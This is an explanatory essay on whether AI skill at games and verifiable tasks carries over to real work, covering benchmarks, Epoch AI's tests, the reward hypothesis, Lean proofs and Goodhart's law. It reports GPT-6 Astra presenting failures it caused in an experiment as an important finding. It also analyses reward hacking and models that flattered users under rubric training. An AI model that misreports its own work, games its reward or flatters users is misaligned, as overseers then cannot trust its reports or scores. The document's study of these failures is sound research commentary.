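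This result is more surprising than anything from the chess lessons, but it has a plausible explanation. A language model plays by writing out its reasoning before it moves, so rewarding wins also rewards reasoning habits that lead to wins, such as going through the possible cases one at a time or weighting a gain by its probability. Those habits are also useful in mathematics. AlphaZero could not have gained anything similar, because its network takes in board positions and cannot read a mathematics problem.

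The comparison group matters here, as it does with chess lessons. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained some of Alibaba's language models with random rewards, and the models' mathematics scores still rose substantially. The same training did little for models from other companies. The Alibaba models probably improved because they already had the ability and almost any further training brought it out. An improvement after game training is therefore convincing only if it appears in several kinds of model and clearly exceeds what random rewards produce.

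Even if skill at games predicts skill at other work, the transfer would be between tasks with definite answers, such as poker and arithmetic, whose results a computer can check. Working through the cases carefully would also help a doctor with a diagnosis, but it would not help much when a patient and her family disagree about what the treatment should achieve.

### Getting easy questions right every time

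*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether AI models that manage very hard tasks are also reliable on easy ones. Its 544 questions are ones most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that differ only in details. For every family, at least three out of four people had solved the original question, typically in about a minute.

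Each model answered every question six times. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4 per cent. The main score is stricter, because it is the probability that four attempts at each of a family's four questions, 16 in all, would all be correct. A single mistake in the six attempts at a question limits the whole family's score to at most a third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts exclude that mistake. On this measure GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent, the best of 18 models, and Claude Fable 5.2 came ninth with 73.7 per cent.

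If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been random, it would have had only about a 70 per cent chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong, so asking it again would hardly help. Asking a different model may not help either, since models often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant but mostly solved the other three.

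People also make silly mistakes, and in this exam they made more of them than the best models did. A single person answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed those that too many people missed. The researchers didn't ask people to answer the same question repeatedly or to solve all its variants, so we don't know how they would do on the stricter measure. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the exam is good at finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use.

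People and models have difficulty with different types of question. Across 19 types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, were among the models' worst types. Kelly and colleagues compared slightly different sets of questions for people and models, so only the order of difficulty means much. That order matters when someone uses a system's skill at Go to predict how well it will work on a hospital ward. Go is very hard for people and reading a label on a bottle is easy, but neither fact reliably indicates which will be hard for a machine.

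### Grading models on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested whether AI models could do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the group gave six models 11 tasks taken from that work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders marked the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

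Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so severely that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. The two percentages measure different things and can't be compared precisely, but the model worked out the rules of new games almost perfectly and still misunderstood an experiment it had set up itself.

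Newer models also fell short of what Epoch expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though it had the best score in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests reliability on easy questions.

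Epoch's test is much closer to deployment than any game, because the people who set the standard would also use the work. But the test is small and covers a single organisation, whose staff broadly agree on what makes a good chart or article and can discard a bad one before it harms anyone. Hospitals often lack both this agreement and the chance to discard bad work before it does harm.

The scores may also understate how useful the models are, because a test that drops tasks once models master them keeps only the tasks they can't yet do. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step.

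Among the remaining tasks, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had plenty of earlier graphics to copy from, while a human designer made a simple one. How clearly a task is defined is probably a better guide to whether to give it to a model than how well the model plays games.

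## Which real tasks can be turned into games

How clearly a task is defined depends partly on the people who set it. For decades, mathematicians looked for faster ways to multiply matrices without treating the problem as a game. In 2022 DeepMind researchers gave it a board, moves and a score, and a system based on AlphaZero broke records that had stood for up to fifty years. If every task could be turned into a game this way, the only obstacle to using such systems in hospitals and courts would be finding the right description of the work. Some of AlphaZero's developers hold a similar view.

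### The case for reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if Sutton and McCarthy are both right, a good enough method for maximising reward would solve AI.

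In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that pursuing almost any one reward in a rich enough world demands perception, memory, planning and social skill, so nobody needs to train these abilities separately. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. Their main evidence is Go, where researchers used to study openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero acquired all of these skills by maximising wins. They also conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error would develop general intelligence in practice, though they give no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

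"Reward Is Enough" argues that the choice of reward hardly matters for producing intelligence. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a pebble-collecting company. That may be right, but it doesn't help a hospital decide what to reward. If nearly any reward produces intelligence, a system's intelligence is no evidence that its designers chose a reward worth maximising.

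Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, supports this point with another of their examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The robot could get a permanent perfect score by disposing of the utensils, the pets and the family. Constraints can be added to the reward, but Glukhov replies that a person has to think of them and check them again when the household changes, such as when a parakeet or a toddler joins it. The objection doesn't refute the claim about abilities, since the robot would need plenty of ability to do all that, but it shows that someone outside the robot has to know what a good kitchen is like.

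In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) try to explain where suitable rewards could come from. They argue that AI companies have nearly used up the best human-written data, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond human ability. They also argue that relying on human judges can limit a system. If an expert rates a cake recipe without baking it, the system can never discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted. They call such signals *grounded rewards*, and think the world is full of them, from exam results to carbon dioxide levels.

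No single signal will suit every user, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests a neural network that selects and combines signals to fit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the network's choices over time. Critics doubt that such corrections would keep a very capable agent safe, an objection that relates to the wider problem of agents exploiting the scores they are given.

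Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained in simulation did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with many "seemingly ill-defined rewards". Their proposal seems most promising where one person has the goal and soon finds out whether the system has met it, as with the cake, and least promising where patients, families and hospitals want different things.

### What a single number can express

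Whether every goal can be a reward is partly a mathematical question, and Bowling and colleagues answered it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They then prove that a reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

1. *Completeness*: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
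2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
4. *Continuity*: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighted coin makes a gamble between the apple and the chocolate exactly as good as the banana.
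5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same first step before two histories can shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it.

The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. The fifth allows a learner to collect the reward step by step. If *t* is the first step and *h* is everything after it, the value *u* of the whole history is

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

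Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for the first step, and *γ*(*t*), a number between 0 and 1, is how much the rest counts.

Sensible goals can break these axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants as many fares as possible, provided that it averages no more than five complaints a day. Plan A brings 60 fares and five complaints a day, and plan B brings 100 fares and ten complaints. The firm prefers A, because B breaks its limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin each morning and leaves the taxis in the garage if it lands tails. Plan A then averages 30 fares and 2.5 complaints a day, and plan B averages 50 fares and five complaints. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Engineers can still optimise under such a limit, but they have to handle it separately from the reward.

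The fifth axiom fails when how good an action is depends on what the agent does elsewhere. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. One of its examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might clean a kitchen and a bathroom in turn, using either a red or a blue cloth. For hygiene, its owner wants it to use a different colour in each room, but doesn't mind which room gets which.

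The owner has to choose four numbers, one for each pairing of room and cloth. Both good policies should earn the same total, say 10:

- kitchen red + bathroom blue = 10
- kitchen blue + bathroom red = 10

The four numbers therefore add up to 20. The two bad policies, red in both rooms and blue in both rooms, together also use each number once, so their totals add up to 20 as well. At least one of them must earn 10 or more, so the robot has no reason to avoid that unhygienic policy, whatever numbers the owner picks.

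The designer can fix this by having the state record which cloth the robot used last, then rewarding a change of colour. AlphaZero's designers similarly gave the program extra grids for castling rights and repeated positions. This failure is fairly easy to repair if somebody notices that the state omits something important. Some other goals are harder to express with rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines goals with several objectives, goals that involve caution about risk, and *modal* goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One modal goal is to always remain able to return to the starting point.

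### Values that can't be ranked

Completeness is the axiom that matters most for hospitals and courts. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that it rules out the possibility that two values, such as happiness and justice, can't be compared. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length.

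A person who can't rank two options may not be indifferent between them. Philosophers test for indifference by slightly improving one option. Suppose someone can't say whether a career in law or in music would be better for her. If she were indifferent, an extra ten pounds a year for the lawyer would make her prefer law. It plainly wouldn't, so she isn't indifferent.

A stronger defense of the reward hypothesis is that a system must do something, and whatever it does amounts to a ranking. A judge, for example, has to decide on bail eventually, even if liberty and public safety are hard to compare. But reaching a decision doesn't show how much liberty is worth, since a coin toss would also produce one. If the values can't be ranked, a reward that ranks them reflects somebody's decision, and the people affected may reasonably ask who made it. Researchers can also keep several scores separate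 and have the system present the options that do best on different ones, but then a person has to choose among them.

### A reward that exists and a reward someone can write down

Even where all five axioms hold, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues take the preferences as given. In their example of a driverless taxi between an airport and a university, somebody would still have to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in danger, in situations nobody has yet imagined. Abel, Dabney and colleagues quote an earlier paper's complaint that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

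Abel and colleagues offer algorithms that find a Markov reward for a task or report that none exists. The algorithms are fast, but they need a complete description of the environment and, in the simplest version, a list of every acceptable policy. Only someone who already knew how to do the task could supply that list. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A reward that is right in a simulated hospital ward could therefore be wrong in a real one, even if the goal is the same.

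Chess has none of these difficulties because its rules define who has won. In most of the real tasks that researchers have successfully turned into games, people could already say exactly what they wanted.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices to draw graphics and run neural networks. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though his method needs some extra additions. Applied twice, it multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

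*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for better ways to multiply matrices by playing a game. The state is a three-dimensional block of numbers representing the part of the answer that the algorithm doesn't yet supply. Each move adds one multiplication to the algorithm, specifying which entries of the first matrix to combine, which entries of the second to combine, and where in the answer to use the product. The software subtracts that contribution from the block, and the game ends when every number in the block is zero. The player loses one point per move, so the algorithm with the fewest multiplications gets the best score.

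AlphaTensor's game often has more than a trillion possible moves, far more than Go, but its search was much like AlphaZero's. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix, it reduced the best known number of multiplications from 80 to 76 in ordinary arithmetic. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat one of its other records within days, so AlphaTensor had not always found the best possible solution.

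The conversion lost nothing, because a finished game corresponds exactly to a correct recipe. In Juul's terms it is an implementation, like chess on a computer. The number of multiplications is still a proxy for speed, since additions and memory access also take time. The researchers dealt with this by running the recipes on particular chips and rewarding short running times, which led to recipes 10 to 20 per cent faster than the standard ones on those chips. They could do this because running time can be measured directly.

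### Holding plasma in a reactor

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to produce energy by nuclear fusion. The plasma is unstable, and engineers usually design a separate controller for each aspect of its position and shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave and colleagues (2022) trained a single neural network to control the magnets of a tokamak in Lausanne.

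When the task is controlling a plasma, the state is 92 measurements from the machine, and a move sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils, 10,000 times a second. Physicists specify the plasma they want, and the score combines several measures of how closely the plasma matches that specification. An attempt ends with a large penalty if the plasma leaves safe limits.

The reactor can hold plasma for only about three seconds and then needs around 15 minutes to cool down. Millions of practice runs were impossible, so the network trained in a simulator. Because the simulator was unreliable in some conditions, the researchers penalised the network for entering them. The controller then ran on the real machine without further training and produced a range of plasma shapes, including two separate droplets at once.

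In Juul's terms, the simulated tokamak is an adaptation, with the same risk as a simulated ward. That risk was manageable because the physics was well understood, the researchers knew roughly where their simulator went wrong, and they could try the result on a real machine, where a failed run would waste time and perhaps damage some equipment. They also had to choose how to combine several measures into one score, as a hospital would. But physicists who disagreed about the formula could still check the instruments and agree on whether the plasma had held the requested shape.

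### Formal proof as a game

Mathematics can be turned into a game with a *proof assistant*, software that checks proofs. Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language, and other mathematicians decide whether to believe them. The best-known proof assistant is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. In Lean, a theorem and its proof are computer code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against fixed rules of logic.

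Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The starting state contains the known facts, that *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*, and the goal, which is to find a whole number whose double is *a* + *b*. Each move is a line of code. If the player first proposes *k* + *m*, Lean replaces the goal with a smaller one, to prove that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). The player then calls a routine for simple algebra, which proves this and wins the game because no goals remain. If the player had proposed *k* − *m* instead, the remaining goal would generally be false, and the player couldn't have finished.

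Like the rules of Go, the proof assistant determines which moves are legal, what position follows each one, and when the game is over. A program can try any number of proofs, starting again after each failure, and a failed proof harms nobody. A player can type anything, so the list of possible moves is open-ended, but this matters little because the software can reject invalid input.

A *verifier* is a procedure that mechanically decides whether an output is correct, and Lean's kernel is about as strict as a verifier can be. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from the kernel much as AlphaZero learned from the rules of chess. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the proof system. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International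 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

A proof-finding program has no opponent to challenge it, as a Go program does, so it needs a supply of problems. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but the program could still practise on them. For the contest, where the translations had to be accurate, people translated the problems by hand.

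| | Matrix multiplication | Plasma control | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The part of the answer still missing | 92 measurements | Known facts and remaining goals |
| Move | One multiplication | Voltages for 19 coils | One line of code |
| Score | Fewest multiplications, or shortest running time | Closeness to the chosen plasma | A complete proof |
| What settles the result | Arithmetic, or a clock | Instruments on the real reactor | The kernel |
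| What people decide | Which matrices and chips matter | Which plasma to aim for | Which theorem to prove, and how to state it |

### The proofs of 2026

By May 2026, Aaronson had reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that a successor called AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and formalised its proofs in Lean. In September, OpenAI stated and proved, entirely in Lean, a major result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, held back one of his own results because Lean had not finished checking it.

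The pace then increased. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, even slightly improving on the approximate answers that standard methods give is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, and that Lean checked the main result.

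In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the most famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a library of about 819,000 theorems and lemmas with no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

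No panel of referees could have read the proof, yet mathematicians knew within a day that it was right. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies it with four checks: the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and the proof is valid. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published these tests nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

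The last three checks are mechanical. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof, so a bug in Lean's own kernel is unlikely to explain the result. This is a notable success for the game model. A program can search far beyond what people understand and still produce a proof they can rely on, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

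Companies hope the benefits will spread beyond mathematics. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. Training on proofs may improve a system's reasoning elsewhere, but these particular results were trustworthy because the kernel checked the proofs, and it can't check a hospital's decisions.

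### What the checker leaves to people

The first of the four checks, that the statement is right, needs human readers. Their task was easier in this case because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, well before anyone had a proof. Experts had examined that statement, and Alpöge couldn't have adjusted it to suit the argument.

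Formal mathematical statements are easy to get wrong. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one, so (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but someone who forgets them can write a formula that looks like a well-known conjecture and has a trivial proof. A subtler mistake is to formalize a different version of the question from the one people care about. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle correctly proved a statement listed as one of Erdős's problems, but mathematicians soon noticed that the statement was an easier version of the question specialists had been working on.

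Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* makes the same point about software. Lean can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people meant. The specification for a sorting program is short, since it only requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in order. For a program that decides who gets a hospital bed, writing the specification is most of the difficulty, and proving that the program follows it would not settle disagreements about what the specification should require.

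The kernel also doesn't measure a theorem's importance. It would check a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that he was impressed by AI solutions to problems he hadn't cared about, then shaken when a new batch included one he had worked on for years as a student. He says he can feel the importance of these problems "in my bones". Mathematicians develop this sense over their careers by seeing which questions prove fruitful, and they often disagree about which problems are important.

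Verifying a proof does not explain it. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the argument from beginning to end. Mathematicians want explanations partly because the ideas in one proof help with the next, so a correct proof that nobody follows gives them only part of what they want. They can take their time looking for an explanation, but a patient who has already received an unexplained treatment may not have that time.

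### Written criteria where no exact check exists

Most work has no kernel, so researchers have looked for weaker substitutes. A popular one is a *rubric*, a list of written criteria like those teachers use to mark essays. Another language model awards points for each criterion an answer meets, and the total becomes the reward.

A letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler could be scored with a rubric that gives five points for describing the fault, three for asking for a repair by a certain date and two for being polite, and takes away four for an empty threat of legal action. A polite letter that describes the fault but sets no date would get seven points out of ten, or three if it also made an empty threat. The points for each criterion are more informative than a single overall mark, and a tenant who dislikes the result can see which criterion to dispute.

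OpenAI built a large test of this kind, *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), for which 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 conversations about health. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model, which improved on HealthBench by up to about 30 per cent, in relative terms, over models trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge. Some of this gain may reflect practice at satisfying lists of criteria, since HealthBench also uses rubrics, and neither team measured whether patients got better.

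Rubrics have also helped with writing. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) improved a model's results on open-ended tasks by about five percentage points with only about 5,000 training examples. However, the researchers had to add criteria to stop the model from flattering users and praising its own answers.

The most impressive results come from mathematics in ordinary language. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to grade written proofs as wrong, partly right or fully right, using marks from human experts, and another to check whether the faults the grader found were real. A third model learned to write proofs that would earn high grades, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. The system didn't use a proof assistant, so an exact check isn't essential.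 But competent mathematicians who read the same proof carefully nearly always agree on whether it works, so the grader had a settled standard to learn.

For letters, medical advice and most other work, the experts who write the criteria may agree on many of them but disagree about how to weight them. Averaging their views gives a usable score but doesn't resolve the disagreement. A rubric can also miss the most important requirement. In Epoch AI's test, for example, the leading models met most of the requirements but produced nothing a manager would have accepted without changes. A model trained on those scores would have earned most of the available reward for work Epoch couldn't use.

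## What happens when a proxy objective is optimised

Even a game's own score can be the wrong thing to maximise. In the video game *CoastRunners*, players race motorboats around a course but earn points only for hitting targets along the way. OpenAI used the game to test learning programs, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a program that found a lagoon where it could steer in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

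People who play *CoastRunners* usually want to win the race, so a score that ignores their position does little harm, but the program's only goal was the score. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a *shaping reward*, which gives points along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, unless they are *potential-based*. In the simplest potential-based scheme, every position has a fixed value and the agent earns only the change in value when it moves. If the boat gained a point for each metre towards the finish and lost one for each metre back, a lap of the lagoon would earn no net points.

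OpenAI found this mistake easily, because anyone who watched the boat could see that it wasn't racing.

### When a proxy is hackable

To prove anything about reward hacking, researchers need a more exact definition. Let the *true reward* be a number that expresses what people want, and the *proxy reward* the number that training uses. For a policy *π*, *J*<sub>true</sub>(*π*) and *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(*π*) are the average totals it earns of each. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, restate a definition that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, *π* and *π′*, for which

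*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(*π*) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(*π′*) but *J*<sub>true</sub>(*π*) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(*π′*)

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy *π* to another policy *π′* raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that hardly any proxy is unhackable when the agent can choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random. The proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards must treat all policies as equally good.

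Suppose a tutoring program can give a pupil one of three lessons whose true values are 0, 1 and 2, and a test scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. The test ranks the lessons correctly, but it can misrank mixtures of them. Giving the third lesson 60 per cent of the time and the first 40 per cent has an average true value of 1.2, which is better than the 1 from always giving the second. On the test, however, the mixture averages 1.2 and the second lesson scores 1.5. This conflict would disappear if the program had to give the same lesson every time. Skalse and colleagues likewise found that useful unhackable proxies can exist when the agent has only a limited set of policies.

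Almost any proxy can mislead someone who is comparing two particular policies, but training on the proxy doesn't necessarily lead to a bad outcome. For example, a program that maximised the test score would still give the third lesson every time, which is the best thing it could do.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition closer to ordinary usage, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on it. The definition starts from a *reference policy*, such as the way people do the task now. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy leads to. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. *CoastRunners* fits this definition well. Among people who are trying to race, those who hit more targets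 have probably also covered more of the course, but that correlation need not hold for a boat that never leaves the lagoon.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes at least four ways the collapse can happen.

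*Regressional* failures come from ordinary imprecision in the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who recruits only by height will get players whose height is more exceptional than their play. *Extremal* failures occur when selection goes beyond the range in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal was observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

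In a *causal* failure, acting on the measure changes its connection with the goal. For example, a company may choose a site for windmills because the wind there is strong, then build so many that they slow the wind down. *Adversarial* failures involve other people with their own aims. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

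The boat in the lagoon is mainly an extremal failure, since it left the range of behaviour in which score and racing were correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that extremal error is harder to foresee, and therefore to prevent, than regressional error, which someone can correct with ordinary statistics if they know roughly how imprecise the measure is. With extremal error, the relationship between the measure and the goal may hold in every case anyone has checked and then change sharply.

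### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose a company has 1,000 applicants for a job and hires the one with the highest test score. Each applicant's score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is how good they would be at the job and *X* is the test's error. *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The person hired therefore has an expected true value of about 2.3.

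That is lower than the score suggests, and lower than the 3.2 the company would get if it could observe true value directly, but far better than the 0 it would get by hiring at random. Testing more people raises the expected true value further, to about 3.4 with a million applicants. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) therefore calls this only a weak form of Goodhart's law.

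The result is very different if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², so that one applicant in 100 gets more than 10 extra points and one in 10,000 gets more than 100. The winner of 1,000 now typically scores nearly 40 but has an expected true value of only about 0.1, because the company has found the applicant with the luckiest error. A larger search makes this worse, and with a million applicants the benefit practically vanishes.

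Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the options that meet it falls back to the average for all options. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

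A bug that let a program write its own score would produce an enormous error of this kind. Capping the reward, as an exam marked out of 100 does, limits the size of the error, but a program may still cheat to get full marks.

Light tails aren't enough if error and true value are related. A test might measure very good and very bad applicants exactly, but make normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, for anyone whose true value is between −1 and 1. As the company demands higher scores, most of those who pass will be fairly ordinary applicants with large errors. The expected true value of those who pass will approach 1 but never exceed it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and true value are probably not independent in real reward models.

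### What the proxy leaves out

Even a proxy that measures one thing perfectly can cause problems if it omits another. Suppose a school divides 100 hours between maths, which the government tests, and music, which it doesn't. The true value of the timetable is √(maths hours) + √(music hours), because the first hours of each subject do the most good. The school starts with 16 hours of maths and 84 of music, for a value of about 13.2. It then moves hours from music to maths to raise its test results. The value rises at first, reaching about 14.1 at an even split. After that, maths results keep improving but the value falls, reaching 10 when no music is left.

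Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result about incomplete proxies in 2020. They assumed that people value several attributes of the world, that these attributes compete for limited resources, and that the proxy omits at least one of them. Optimising such a proxy as far as possible drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. Under further conditions, the loss of value to people has no limit. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes their work as a formal version of the intuition that omitting some of our preferences from an AI's goal could be catastrophic.

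The theorem depends on the assumption about resources. If the school raised its maths results with a better textbook, music would lose nothing. The theorem also does not apply to a school that stops at an even split, though its managers could tell when to stop only if they were also paying attention to music.

Experiments have produced the same rise and fall. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward for training the first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward and could measure as often as they liked. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold model, then optimised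 language models to score highly on the smaller ones.

They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy *P* and an old one *Q*, it is

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

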